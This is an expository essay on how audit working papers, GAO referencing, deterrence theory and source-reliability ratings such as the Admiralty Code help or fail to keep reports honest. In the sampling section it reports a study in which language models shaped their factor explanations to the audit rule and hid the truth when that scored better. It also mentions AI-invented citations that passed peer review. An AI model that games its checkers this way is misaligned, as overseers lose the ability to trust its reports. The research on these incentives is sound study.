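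Tying figures to working papers is more complicated at large companies, where several offices or firms may share the audit. If another firm audits Corrie's Polish subsidiary, that firm can keep the detailed working papers, but the main office needs access to them. Before releasing its report, the main office must also obtain and review certain documents, including a record of how the Polish figures fit into the group's accounts and any significant findings that contradict the other firm's conclusions.

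The paragraphs described here stand in the amended version of AS 1215 that takes effect on 15 December 2026.

### Applying the method to sentences

Company accounts contain statements in words as well as figures. A note to Corrie's accounts might say that no single customer owes more than 10 per cent of the total, and an auditor could test it by finding the largest balance on C-1. GAO has to test many more statements of this kind, because many of its reports describe at length how a government programme works and why it goes wrong.

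GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing Fact-Based Information* (2019), an article for the public, describes how GAO checks the figures and statements in its reports. A team of several analysts, with help from a lawyer, a methods specialist and others, gathers documents, interviews people and writes a draft. The team then links every sentence to the evidence for it, a step GAO calls indexing. Indexing once required many binders of paper and a marked-up copy of the draft, but GAO now does it electronically.

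Next, an analyst who did not work on the report, called the referencer, checks each link in a step known as independent referencing. The referencer decides whether the evidence behind each sentence is sufficient and credible, and approves or rejects the sentence.

GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* describe the referencer as an experienced auditor who is independent of the audit. The referencer checks that facts, figures and dates are correct, that the evidence in the file adequately supports the findings, and that the conclusions and recommendations follow logically from the evidence.

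Consider an invented draft about a highways agency:

> The agency inspected 412 of its 530 bridges in 2025 because it was short of inspectors. It should hire more.

The team has indexed both numbers to an extract from the agency's database and the explanation to an interview with a district manager. The referencer opens the extract, counts 412 inspections and finds that 18 of the 530 bridges closed in 2023. The team therefore needs to correct or explain the figure of 530.

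The words "because it was short of inspectors" are a bigger problem. The manager did say this, and the link leads to her interview, which appears to support the sentence. But she has been asking for a larger budget and knows only one district. The standards treat testimony as more reliable when the speaker is unbiased, knows the subject directly and can speak freely. The referencer could reject the sentence until the team finds staffing records or attributes the claim to the manager. The recommendation may also fail, because even an agency short of inspectors might do better to hire contractors.

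A financial auditor's tick mark usually records a narrow comparison between two numbers. Referencing a sentence requires more judgment, since a single word such as "because" can imply more than the evidence supports.

A referencer who checks the draft sentence by sentence can easily miss an omission. The GAO standards help with this by requiring auditors to get the audited organisation's views on the findings and to include its comments, or a summary of them, in the report. If the auditors disagree with a comment, they have to explain why. The highways agency knows its own operations and has every reason to point out, say, that a flood closed the roads to sixty bridges for most of the year. It has less reason to mention facts that would make it look worse.

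### Who settles disagreements

Neither GAO's 2019 article nor the description of referencing in the current standards specifies who decides when a referencer rejects a sentence and the team insists on it. GAO has had written procedures for handling referencers' comments for decades. Its *Communications Manual* (1993) covered this, along with referencers' qualifications, a checklist for their work and changes that the team made to the draft after referencing. The manual also included referencing among the quality controls for GAO's videos.

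This matters because the team leader usually wants to publish and the referencer will soon go back to other work. If the leader could overrule objections without a record, referencing would depend heavily on how stubborn the referencer was. It would be safer for a manager outside the team to decide and record the reason in the file, much as the PCAOB requires for disagreements within an audit team.

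GAO also reviews its own quality controls every year. Every three years a group of auditors from other countries examines its work, including how well the indexers and referencers did their jobs. The GAO article gives no figures on how many sentences referencers reject or how many errors they miss, so it is good evidence of how GAO intends the process to run but much weaker evidence of how well it works.

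### What government auditors must do

GAO writes the standards for its own audits and for other auditors of federal, state and local government programmes. Its *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), often called the Yellow Book, apply to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

Much of what the rules for government audits require resembles the rules for company audits. Government auditors must also prepare a file that an experienced outsider could understand. Before the report comes out, the file should contain the evidence for the findings and a record that a supervisor reviewed it. Auditors don't have to keep copies of everything they examined and can instead identify a record by its file or case number. This saves space, but a later reviewer then depends on whoever holds the original.

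Referencing is optional, however. The GAO standards recommend it only as "one way" to help an organisation prepare accurate reports. GAO's *Report Content*, a web version of the guidance that appears to come from the previous edition, uses nearly the same words, so the latest revision doesn't seem to have weakened the recommendation.

The 2024 revision does require each audit organisation to have a system for managing the quality of its work. The *Toolkit for Implementing Quality Management Risk Assessments, 2024 Government Auditing Standards* (2025) lists seven measures that every such system must include. It comes from CIGIE, a council of federal inspectors general, who audit and investigate government agencies from within. The measures include a yearly written confirmation from staff that they have followed the independence rules, and a policy for deciding when an audit needs an additional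 quality review. Referencing is not one of the seven, so an inspector general's office can meet the standards without having an outsider check each sentence, if it manages the risk of error in some other way.

The standards are firmer about evidence found to be inadequate after publication. Auditors should tell the officials who received the report and other known users, so that they stop relying on the unsupported findings. If the report is on the auditors' website, they should take it down and post a notice saying so. They then decide whether to do the missing work, after which they can reissue the report with new findings or repost the original if its findings hold up.

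## Theory: when a checkable link keeps a writer honest

A writer can type a false endnote as easily as a true one. The usual reason to expect links to help anyway is that they let readers expose false statements with little effort, so a writer who fears exposure has a reason to avoid making them.

### The deterrence condition

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) described running late while driving to a student's oral examination in the 1960s. He weighed the chance of a parking ticket and the size of the fine against the price of a car park, and parked on the street. His *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published 1968) builds a general theory of lawbreaking on this kind of calculation. In the simplest version, which Polinsky and Shavell (2005) set out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, people break a rule only if their gain exceeds the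 chance of detection times the fine.

The same reasoning applies to a writer who would gain G from an unsupported statement and lose L if somebody caught it. If p is the chance of that happening, the threat works only when

p × L > G

Suppose R.O., the auditor on the Corrie Pumps job, is tempted to mark a balance as matching the customer's signed reply when no reply has come. Chasing the reply would take three hours, which she values at $150. If her firm found out, she would lose a promotion worth $6,000 to her. The threat of losing it therefore deters her if p, the chance that the firm finds out, is above 2.5 per cent.

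R.O. loses the promotion only if a reviewer opens the link, notices that the reply is missing and refuses to treat it as an innocent slip. If the reviewer opens one link in ten, always notices a missing reply and accepts the excuse half the time, p is 5 per cent. If a busier reviewer opened only one link in thirty, p would fall below 2 per cent, and R.O. would be better off skipping the work.

Links mainly affect how many statements a reviewer has time to check. A reviewer who doubts the balance can follow the cross-reference to Denholm's letter and check it in a minute, instead of writing to Denholm and waiting for an answer. The reviewer still has to notice any fault, which is easy when a letter is missing but takes judgment when an inference is doubtful, like the one behind the Tolm forecast.

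The effect on G is less clear. Links make cheating more work, since R.O. might have to forge a letter to go with her tick mark. But requiring a letter for every balance also slows down honest work, so skipping the check saves more time. And G can be far more than a few hours' pay, for instance when an accounting firm fears losing a large client.

A false link can increase L, because a tick mark for a letter that nobody received looks like a lie, whereas a sentence with no source might just be overconfident. But somebody still has to impose a penalty. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes how the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) grades a random selection of its reports every six months. The agency announces the scores only in aggregate because it wants to improve training, not to criticise individuals. That aim may be sensible, but aggregate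 scores give an individual analyst little reason to fear a bad grade.

In the simplest theory, rare checks with a heavy penalty deter as well as frequent checks with a light one, and they cost less. Polinsky and Shavell discuss several reasons why this fails. People can't pay more than they own, and heavy penalties may make juries reluctant to convict and offenders more careful to hide. A partner might similarly hesitate to end a junior's career over one tick mark. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the punishment, although he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. If that view is right, links have an advantage, since they work mostly by raising the chance of being caught.

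Checkable links don't keep a writer honest if nobody checks them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-invented references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Automated reference checks cost a few cents per paper, according to a study cited in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), but peer review did not include systematic citation checks. Many of the writers may also not have known that the references were false. The threat of exposure can't deter a mistake that a writer doesn't suspect, and at most it can make the writer check more carefully.

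### Checking a sample

Suppose a report has 400 links, 8 of them bad, and a reviewer opens 40 at random. The chance that the first is sound is 392/400. If it is, the chance for the second is 391/399, and so on down to 353/361 for the fortieth. Multiplying the forty fractions gives the chance that all forty links are sound, about 43 per cent, so the reviewer has about a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one bad link. The table gives the chance for other cases.

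| Bad links among 400 | Reviewer opens 40 | Reviewer opens 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 8 | 57% | 90% |
| 20 | 88% | over 99% |

Sampling will therefore usually expose a careless report but can easily miss a single false statement. A reviewer would have to open 360 of the 400 links to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one bad one. This is a serious weakness when a report's main conclusion depends on one link, as the depth of the harbour at Tolm does. A reviewer can reduce the risk by opening every link behind the main conclusions and sampling the rest.

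Each additional bad link adds less to a dishonest writer's risk of exposure than the one before. If the reviewer checks 40 of the 400 links, the first bad link brings a 10 per cent chance of exposure, but the eighth adds only about 5 percentage points to the existing risk. If the penalty is the same for one bad link as for eight, a writer who has decided to risk one has less reason to stop there. The reviewer could open all 400 links whenever the sample contains a bad one, and make the penalty depend on the total number of bad links.

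These figures assume that the writer can't predict which links will be checked. If the reviewer always opens the first link on each page, a writer can put all eight bad links further down without risk. The writer also mustn't know when the checking is over, because any bad links in the rest of the report would then go undetected. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control and studies how to use a limited number of inspections. An inspector can sometimes gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. For example, a reviewer could promise to open 40 randomly chosen links every Friday.

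The writer can also influence the sample if the reviewer uses the report to decide what to check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, analysed this problem for language models that have to report which parts of a question influenced their answer. A checker can alter one part at a time and see whether the answer changes, but lacks the resources to test every part thoroughly. If the checker concentrates on the parts that the model calls important, the model scores best by calling nothing important, because even a truthful claim can lose marks through measurement error. Rewarding the model for each reported part that the checker tests gives it an incentive to add irrelevant ones. Reserving some checks for parts chosen without regard to the report removes the advantage of reporting nothing. When Zhang and colleagues told five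 commercial models exactly how they would be rewarded, the models switched almost every time between hiding the truth and telling it as the rule changed.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a lottery for a similar reason, so that a laboratory can't avoid scrutiny by presenting its strongest claims as minor ones.

For a human writer, leaving something out is the equivalent of silence. A reviewer could check the Tolm report for omissions by picking a few items from the support file, or a few recent articles about the port, and asking why the analyst left them out. The result about bonuses also suggests that ODNI was wise to stop analysts from padding their reading lists.

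Easier checking can leave readers worse informed. In the model in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025), someone who wants acceptance, such as a firm selling a product, spends resources to publish evidence about it. Customers can then spend their own resources to find out the truth. When checking becomes easier for them, the firm may publish less and leave more of the investigating to them. In some cases it publishes nothing, and customers check more often but end up knowing less. The firm in the model can withhold evidence but can't lie. Intelligence analysts and auditors have less freedom to withhold because their rules require certain evidence, so the result applies best to what those rules leave optional, such as ODNI's source summary statement.

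### Documentation as ritual

Critics of documentation doubt that checkers look at the right things. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, gave the classic account of how auditing spread to hospitals, teaching and much else from the early 1980s. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he argues that organisations change so that auditors can audit them. Staff know that the resulting accounts distort their work, but come to treat them as facts after producing them year after year.

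Corrie's $130,000 allowance for bad debts shows how this could happen. Suppose every file must contain a paragraph explaining why the allowance is large enough. An inspector can check in a minute whether the paragraph is there and has the right initials and cross-references, but deciding whether $130,000 is enough could take days. The auditors learn to write excellent paragraphs, partly in time they used to spend finding out which customers were in trouble. Inspection scores rise and investors who hear about them feel safer, but the allowance is no more accurate. A partner impressed by the tidy file might also open fewer links, so the documentation could reduce p.

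On this view, the deterrence condition may be correct, but it applies only to what people check. A high chance of being caught deters writers from leaving out endnotes, but not from making a bad forecast with complete endnotes.

The system for grading US intelligence reports partly supports the critics. Riehle writes that ODNI's evaluators score a random selection of reports against its analytic standards but leave out the standard on accuracy because accuracy is so hard to judge. He also recalls that when he took charge of counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, the evaluation process there was "not serious" and produced little usable data. He and his colleagues revived it, but it didn't last long after he left.

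Tim van Gelder, whose research group studied ODNI's rating scale, reported in 2019 that raters in one of its studies thought the scale encouraged "box-ticking". A tired rater judging whether an analyst properly separated assumptions from facts may just look for sentences labelled as assumptions, and perhaps give more points for more of them. Finding the assumptions that the analyst failed to label is much harder. Van Gelder adds that a thorough evaluation can take as much work as writing the report, which limits how much work links can save a checker. But he was describing research volunteers' impressions, and he says outsiders don't know how well the scale works inside the agencies.

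Riehle quotes a broader complaint from Josh Kerbel, the DIA's chief analytic methodologist in 2016, that the standards could become "the be-all, end-all of what we call analytic quality". Kerbel thinks analysts now have plenty of information but need creativity to see how it fits together, and that a fixed list of rules discourages that creativity. Kerbel (2016), in *The U.S. Intelligence Community Wants Disruptive Change*, retells a possibly apocryphal story about a defence official who made scattered marks on a whiteboard to show what the agencies had collected data on, but who wanted to understand the whole board. An analyst can attach an endnote to each mark, but it is much harder to cite a source for how the marks fit together.

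The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues for modernising ODNI's nine analytic tradecraft standards rather than scrapping them. It warns that tradecraft could become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and notes that relevance to decision-makers is only fifth among the standards. It proposes putting relevance first and extending the rules on uncertainty and confidence to charts and dashboards, because a polished image can make weak evidence look certain.

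### The defenders' reply

Defenders argue that a record made during the work improves the work, even if nobody else opens it. If the Tolm analyst tried to write an endnote for the claim that the port expects no larger cargo ships, the analyst would find that no source supports it. The analyst would then have to label the claim an assumption or look for evidence, and looking might turn up the newspaper story about grain ships.

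The Cipher Brief piece traces this idea to the Cold War, when Sherman Kent, Richards Heuer and others developed methods for analysts to "show their work" because they knew analysts were as prone to bias as anyone else. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* urges Army intelligence to adopt the tradecraft standards as a shared framework for critical thinking. According to the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst Policymaker Relations*, tighter standards would also help settle policymakers' complaints that analysts had not curbed their own biases. These are experienced people's opinions about what should help, not measurements of whether it does.

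A record also lets other people work out what went wrong. If no submarines have arrived at Tolm by 2028, an investigator with the full file can find out whether the engineer misreported the depth, the port changed its plans, or the analyst drew the wrong conclusion from accurate evidence. The CIA would need to fix a different thing in each case. Without the file, the investigator would depend on the analyst's memory, which is likely to be biased in the analyst's favor.

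*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* describes how its researchers recalculated two figures they had already written up, because they could not reproduce them from their records. They later reproduced one older figure exactly, because they had documented which cases it covered. This small example is a favourable one, since people who keep such careful records are probably careful in other ways too.

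Power accepts part of this defence. He thinks audit trails can make an organisation's otherwise vague values visible and practical, and he now describes the problem as a trade-off between risks and benefits. The balance may depend largely on the kind of record. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) takes up Power's warning and contrasts a test that runs and produces logs with a checklist that asks for a paragraph of justification, which authors can game.

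The defence is weakest when the writer compiles the record after reaching a conclusion. If an analyst settles on a forecast and then looks for sources to support it, the endnotes do little to help the analyst think, and they give investigators reasons that played no part in the decision.

### Where the predictions differ

If links deter false statements, more frequent checks or heavier penalties should reduce unsupported conclusions. If linking is a ritual, these changes should mostly produce longer and neater files, with nearly as many skipped tests and weak conclusions as before.

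The views also differ on how readers respond. If readers learn something from source descriptions, they should trust a claim less when its source is weak. If the descriptions mainly reassure them, they should trust a report more for having endnotes and pay little attention to what is in them.

Deterrence theory predicts that the worst failures occurred where the link was missing or where nobody able to judge the evidence could open it. Critics of ritual would expect failures in which the paperwork was in order and several reviewers had signed it.

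The defenders' claim about clearer thinking needs a different test. If it is right, people who have to write down their evidence before they reach a conclusion should judge better even when they know nobody will read it. If they improve only when they expect a reader, the benefit probably comes from fear of exposure or a wish to look competent. If they don't improve in either case, the critics are right about that kind of record.

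## Experiments on ratings of source reliability

Experiments on the Admiralty Code give some evidence on whether source descriptions inform readers or merely reassure them. The code is a two-character rating that a collector, such as the officer who met the informant, attaches to a raw report before an analyst sees it. The source descriptors that US officials read come at a later stage and are written in words.

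### What the grades mean

Naval intelligence officers at the British Admiralty developed the code during the Second World War. NATO later adopted it, so it is also called the NATO system. The letter rates source reliability and the number rates information credibility:

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
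| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A collector gives F to a new source with no record, and 6 to information that can't be compared with anything already known, so neither is the worst grade. Under an older version of the standard, a 1 meant that a separate source had confirmed the information, and a 5 could mean that the information contradicted earlier reports.

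The engineer's report on the harbour at Tolm might have been rated B2. The B would mean that most of his earlier reports had proved right. The 2 would mean that a depth of 12 metres was probably correct given everything else the CIA knew, such as photographs of dredgers at work.

Suppose a harbour pilot who has been right for ten years reports two submarines moored at Tolm, but photographs from the same morning show an empty quay. The collector could rate this report A5, with the A for the pilot's record and the 5 for this one claim. The pilot may have repeated a colleague's joke, or somebody may be using him to spread a lie. An analyst should doubt this report but continue to consider the pilot's other reports.

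NATO tells collectors to grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of the information, because even a reliable source is sometimes wrong and an unreliable one may be right. If a collector lowered the pilot's reliability grade to a D because of one strange report, the analyst would not see that he had reported well for ten years.

### How collectors assign the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) looked at the ratings on reports from a US Army field exercise. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives their main figures. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings. Of the rated reports, 87 per cent had matching grades (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and 74 per cent were B2.

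An analyst who assumed that every rated report was a B2 would therefore have been right about three times in four. Among the other ratings, the two grades matched about as often as they differed. The officers seem to have had a habit of writing B2 more than a habit of matching the two grades.

In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course rated reports for which the school had a model answer. Their ratings differed from the model answer about one time in seven for the source and about half the time for the information. The researchers also gave officers a flow chart of simple questions for choosing a grade, but it made no difference.

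Matching grades aren't necessarily a mistake. Samet points out that if an analyst knows nothing else about a report, the best estimate of its truth is how often its source has been right. Reliable sources should also produce more true reports, so some matching would appear even if every collector followed the instruction perfectly.

A problem arises when a collector bases the information's number grade on the source's letter grade. *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) found signs of this. According to *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), raters appeared to use the source's grade as a cue for the information's grade, but not the reverse.

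This can make an analyst count the same evidence twice. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the port has deepened the harbour, and the engineer is four times as likely to report a deepening if it happened as if it didn't. His report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If the analyst treats the credibility rating of 2 as separate confirmation of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. But if the collector chose the 2 only because the engineer was rated B for reliability, the rating adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

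### How army captains read them

Samet tested 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course, in two sessions two weeks apart. He used nearly the same grades but called the information grade "accuracy", and a 1 meant "confirmed by other sources".

In one task, each captain compared 100 pairs of reports. One report in each pair predicted an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and the captain had to say which attack was more likely. In every pair, one report had the better source grade and the other had the better information grade (A3 against C1, for example). The captains favoured the report with the better information grade 72 per cent of the time in the first session and 78 per cent in the second.

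In another task they gave the probability that a report with a particular rating was true. These are some of the averages:

| | Information 1 | Information 3 | Information 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| Source E | 75% | 40% | 14% |

The probability fell by an average of 28 percentage points between the best and worst source grades, and by 61 points between the best and worst information grades. A captain who saw the pilot's A5 report would probably have disbelieved it, though less firmly than if the same story had come from an unreliable source.

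The captains agreed closely on how to rank the ratings, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains' rankings, but they agreed much less on what the words meant. The probabilities they gave for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. A collector who thinks a source is right 80 per cent of the time could therefore rate it C, and an analyst could read that rating as 40 per cent.

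When Samet gave the 37 captains one grade and asked how likely each value of the other was, only 10 treated the two as independent. At the end of the experiment, 24 said they couldn't truly judge the two separately. More than 80 per cent blamed problems with the scales on the officers using them, although Samet thought most of his evidence pointed to faults in the scales themselves.

The captains also contradicted themselves. A captain might choose an A3 report over a C1 report in the camp task, then give the C1 a higher probability of being true. Kelly and colleagues report that about a third of Samet's comparisons between the two tasks were either inconsistent in this way or ambiguous because the captain gave both ratings the same probability. The vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least sometimes.

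That figure may overstate the captains' inconsistency, because a captain who thought two ratings equally good still had to choose one, and such a choice isn't really a contradiction. Samet also left out every pair in which one report was better on both grades, so the captains saw only the hard cases. But he excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers were incoherent, which probably makes the rest look more consistent than officers in general. He described individuals as relatively consistent, and they were when they repeated the same task two weeks later, but they contradicted themselves when he asked about the same ratings in a different way.

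### Asking the same analyst twice

If the two grades conflict, as in A5, a reader has to decide how to combine them and might do it differently each time. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, using two small experiments with 57 participants in total. Analysts judged how likely information with a given rating was to be accurate, and later judged some of the same ratings again. Their two answers were closer for matching ratings such as A1 than for conflicting ones such as A5.

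Kelly and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2023 study, suspected that the scoring had produced this result. People put A1 near the top of the scale and E5 near the bottom, and the 2023 scoring method tended to show less error for answers near either end. Matching ratings might therefore have looked steadier even if people were no more certain how to read them.

For their new study, the researchers recruited 74 intelligence analysts, 52 Canadian and 22 British, through the analysts' managers. Each analyst saw six ratings with no report attached: A1, E5, A5, E1 and two partly matched ratings, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Using sliders from 0 to 100, the analysts judged how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each rating would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered the trustworthiness question once and the others twice. The researchers then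 repeated the experiment with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, only 13 per cent of whom had come across the scales before.

Both grades strongly affected the answers. The effect size, measured by generalised eta squared on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 for source reliability and 0.48 for information credibility among analysts, and 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. People clearly lower their opinion of information when its source is weak, as we would expect if source descriptions inform them. However, the participants had only the two grades to go on, so the experiment can't show whether a busy analyst with forty reports to read would give the grades the same attention.

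The new score mildly penalised answers near the ends of the scale, and the 2023 pattern disappeared. Analysts were now steadiest on partly matched ratings and least steady on matching ones, with a moderately large gap of 0.65 standard deviations. The gap between partly matched and opposed ratings was 0.28 standard deviations. The abstract describes partly matched ratings as best in both experiments, but among the public the advantage of partly matched over matching ratings was not statistically significant.

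Kelly and colleagues also rescored the 2023 data. The average error was 0.20 for partly matched ratings, 0.23 for opposed ones and 0.30 for matching ones. The new score could be biased against A1 and E5, just as the old one was biased in their favour, so this result doesn't prove that matching ratings confuse people. It is fairer to compare C3, a matching rating, with the opposed ratings A5 and E1, because people place all three nearer the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data the error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This is slight evidence that opposed ratings are harder to read consistently, and the researchers call the question unresolved.

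The results on question wording were clearer. The analysts thought A5 information slightly less likely to be accurate than E1 information, but more trustworthy. Participants were supposed to rate the information, not the person who supplied it, but the word "trustworthy" seems to have drawn their attention to the source. An official who asks "Can we trust this?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Is this true?" In both groups, people's intention to use information followed their judgment of its accuracy much more consistently than their judgment of its trustworthiness.

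Samet's captains gave the information grade far more weight than the source grade, while Kelly's participants mostly weighted the two about equally. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Samet's camps gave people a plausible report to think about. The wording of his scale may also have mattered, because "confirmed by other sources" describes a second piece of evidence, while "completely credible" describes only somebody's opinion.

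None of these experiments tested whether the ratings were right. An A5 rating with no report attached can't be true or false, so the researchers could measure what people inferred from a rating but not whether those inferences made them more accurate.

### Replacing the code

Irwin and Mandel (2019) argue in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* that scales like the Admiralty Code hide subjective judgments when they should guide them. A collector who rates a source B ("usually reliable") has to decide how often "usually" is, which past reports to count, and whether a good record on one subject carries over to another. The analyst who reads the rating doesn't see these decisions. For example, an engineer might be excellent on dredging and hopeless on naval plans, but a single letter wouldn't show the difference.

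They also attribute the popularity of B2 to its being an "accountability sweet spot". A collector who writes B2 presents the source as valuable without seeming overconfident or uncritical. The collector is also unlikely to be caught exaggerating, because it is hard to prove that a source rated "usually" reliable was only "fairly" reliable. A false statement that the engineer saw the survey would be easier to expose.

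Irwin and Mandel propose replacing the fixed scale with flexible guidelines. Collectors would give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, work more closely with analysts, and revise their evaluations as new information arrived. The guidelines include questions for evaluators to consider. For the engineer, these might include how he came to see the survey and whether anyone pays him for each report.

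Samet had reached a similar view in 1975. He proposed a single estimate of how likely a report was to be true, drawn from everything known about it, including the source's record. Agencies would still keep that record for managing their informants. He saw that the hard part would be getting collectors to give accurate estimates, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the reports they rated 70 per cent likely to be true turned out to be true. Of the captains in his study, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 opposed it.

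*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) develops a formal alternative to the code that keeps two dimensions but changes the categories. As Kelly and colleagues describe it, a source is honest, imprecise or dishonest, and the content is true, indeterminate or false. If the pilot had believed a joke, "honest source, false content" would describe his case well. But a collector often can't tell a liar from someone who misremembers, and analysts need ratings most when nobody yet knows whether the content is true.

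### Keeping a short code

A two-character rating is quick to write and needs no translation between allies. It also requires the collector to assess both the source and the claim, even if one assessment influences the other. Hanson (2015), in *The Admiralty Code*, recommends the code to students for this reason, as a simple aid to spotting misinformation. In Kelly and colleagues' experiments, untrained members of the public interpreted the ratings much as analysts did.

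A single probability can also leave out useful information. Samet's captains gave A5 information a 38 per cent chance of being true and E3 information a 40 per cent chance. An analyst who had only those numbers would treat the two reports almost alike, but one who also had the code could see that the A5 report came from a good source who might have been deceived, and ask the collector to go back to him. For the E3 report, looking for a different source would make more sense.

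The simplest improvement would be to keep both characters and add a probability and a sentence of explanation. When Samet asked the captains what form a new single scale should take, 18 of the 37 wanted both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. But the extra writing would take time, and collectors who had to do it for every routine report might start using the same sentence for every B2 rating.

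Mandel took part in the 2019 critique and both recent experiments, so much of the modern case against the code comes from one group of researchers, although they also published the reanalysis that undermined their own 2023 finding. Samet found similar faults decades earlier. But none of these studies directly compared the code with the guidelines Irwin and Mandel proposed to replace it, so there is stronger evidence that the code works poorly than that the guidelines would work better.

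### What a grade adds to a link

A reliability grade helps with only one of the four checks, the one on reliability. The grade is valuable to an official who isn't allowed to open the secret report behind an endnote and knows nothing else about the informant. If the official sees a D where the text sounds confident, they can ask the analyst why.

The grade doesn't help with the other checks. Even a grade of A1 wouldn't make the engineer's report evidence about submarines. If the collector had read the newspaper story about grain ships, the information grade could reflect it, but the official couldn't tell whether the collector had read it.

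Even a letter grade for reliability is only somebody's conclusion. Auditors rank evidence by where it came from and how they obtained it, and a reviewer can usually confirm both from the file. An official who reads "usually reliable" has no similar way to check it. Samet's idea of a running record for each source would help. A collector could then write, for example, that 38 of a source's 45 checkable reports had proved correct, and a reviewer with access to the record could verify the count.

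## Experiments and surveys on preparing and reviewing the work

A reviewer who opens a link can catch a badly supported statement only if they can tell good support from bad. One way to test this ability is to give several reviewers the same report and compare their ratings. If one calls the sourcing excellent and another calls it poor, they can't both be right, and the writer can't tell what standard to meet. Agreement is only limited evidence that the reviewers judged well, because they may all have missed the same fault.

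### Grading reports against Directive 203

In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman describe two experiments of this kind, which ODNI's research arm funded. They asked postgraduate students at two London universities to grade reports with a simplified version of the form that ODNI's own evaluators use. The students rated each report from poor to excellent on eight criteria, including how well it described its sources and how clear its argument was, for a total of up to 24 points.

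Members of an Australian research team had written the reports while testing an online platform for group reasoning. Each report answered a puzzle that came with all the information needed to solve it, so the experimenters had a known standard for a good answer, which is rare with real intelligence reports. The team members had also rated the reports, and the experimenters treated those ratings as expert opinion.

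In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to read the form and then graded 27 reports, with three students grading each report. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three, reading a practice report and agreeing on its marks. They then worked alone, each grading one of 13 reports from the first experiment.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the spread of marks for a single report with the spread of all the marks. Suppose three people give a good report 20, 21 and 19 points, and three others give a bad one 8, 7 and 9. Nearly all the variation comes from the difference between the reports, so the correlation is close to 1. If the good report got 20, 8 and 14 and the bad one got 9, 19 and 13, it would be almost impossible to tell from the marks which was better, and the correlation would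 be about 0. The researchers called anything below 0.40 poor and anything above 0.60 good.

| | Without practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between graders | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 95% confidence interval for agreement | −0.33 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.89 |
| Correlation with the experts' ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Average gap between two graders, in points | 5.4 | 4.1 |

(The first and third rows match by coincidence.)

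The practice may have helped a lot or done nothing; the confidence intervals are too wide to tell. The figure of 0.61 for agreement after practice comes from only ten reports, because three groups were a person short. The true level could be anywhere from none to excellent.

The design may also have made the practice session look more effective than it was. Students who had practised together then graded the same report. If one group had settled on strict marking and another on generous marking, the marks would have been similar within each group and different between reports, which would have raised the intraclass correlation even without more agreement about quality. The researchers also chose the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first experiment, so some improvement was likely by chance. That effect was probably small, since the average gap on those 13 reports had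 been 5.6 points, only slightly above the 5.4 for all 27.

Practice brought graders closer together on how well a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, explained implications and used visual material, but not on its description of sources, the accuracy of its judgments or the logic of its argument. The last three probably matter most to a reader who depends on endnotes. On sources, for example, one grader might call the description of the engineer at Tolm excellent because it explains that he saw the depth survey and had been right before, while another might call it fair because it doesn't explain how he came to see the survey or how often he had been right.

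The results also depended on how the researchers combined the marks. Under a second method, a report earned a grade only if it reached a minimum mark on every criterion, so one harsh mark could lower the grade of the whole report. Agreement by that method was about zero without practice and 0.49 with it. An agency that used this method could blame its reviewers entirely for disagreement that the method had partly caused.

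Marcoci and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about the standards, but they found that practice made a negligible difference to a single grader's reliability. They concluded that no analyst should assess a report alone. ODNI's evaluators already work in pairs, with a third person checking. They also have far more experience than the students, so they may well agree more often. Riehle, whose Defense Department programme trained all its graders to a common standard, thinks training can't completely overcome differences in background and mindset, especially when graders come from different agencies.

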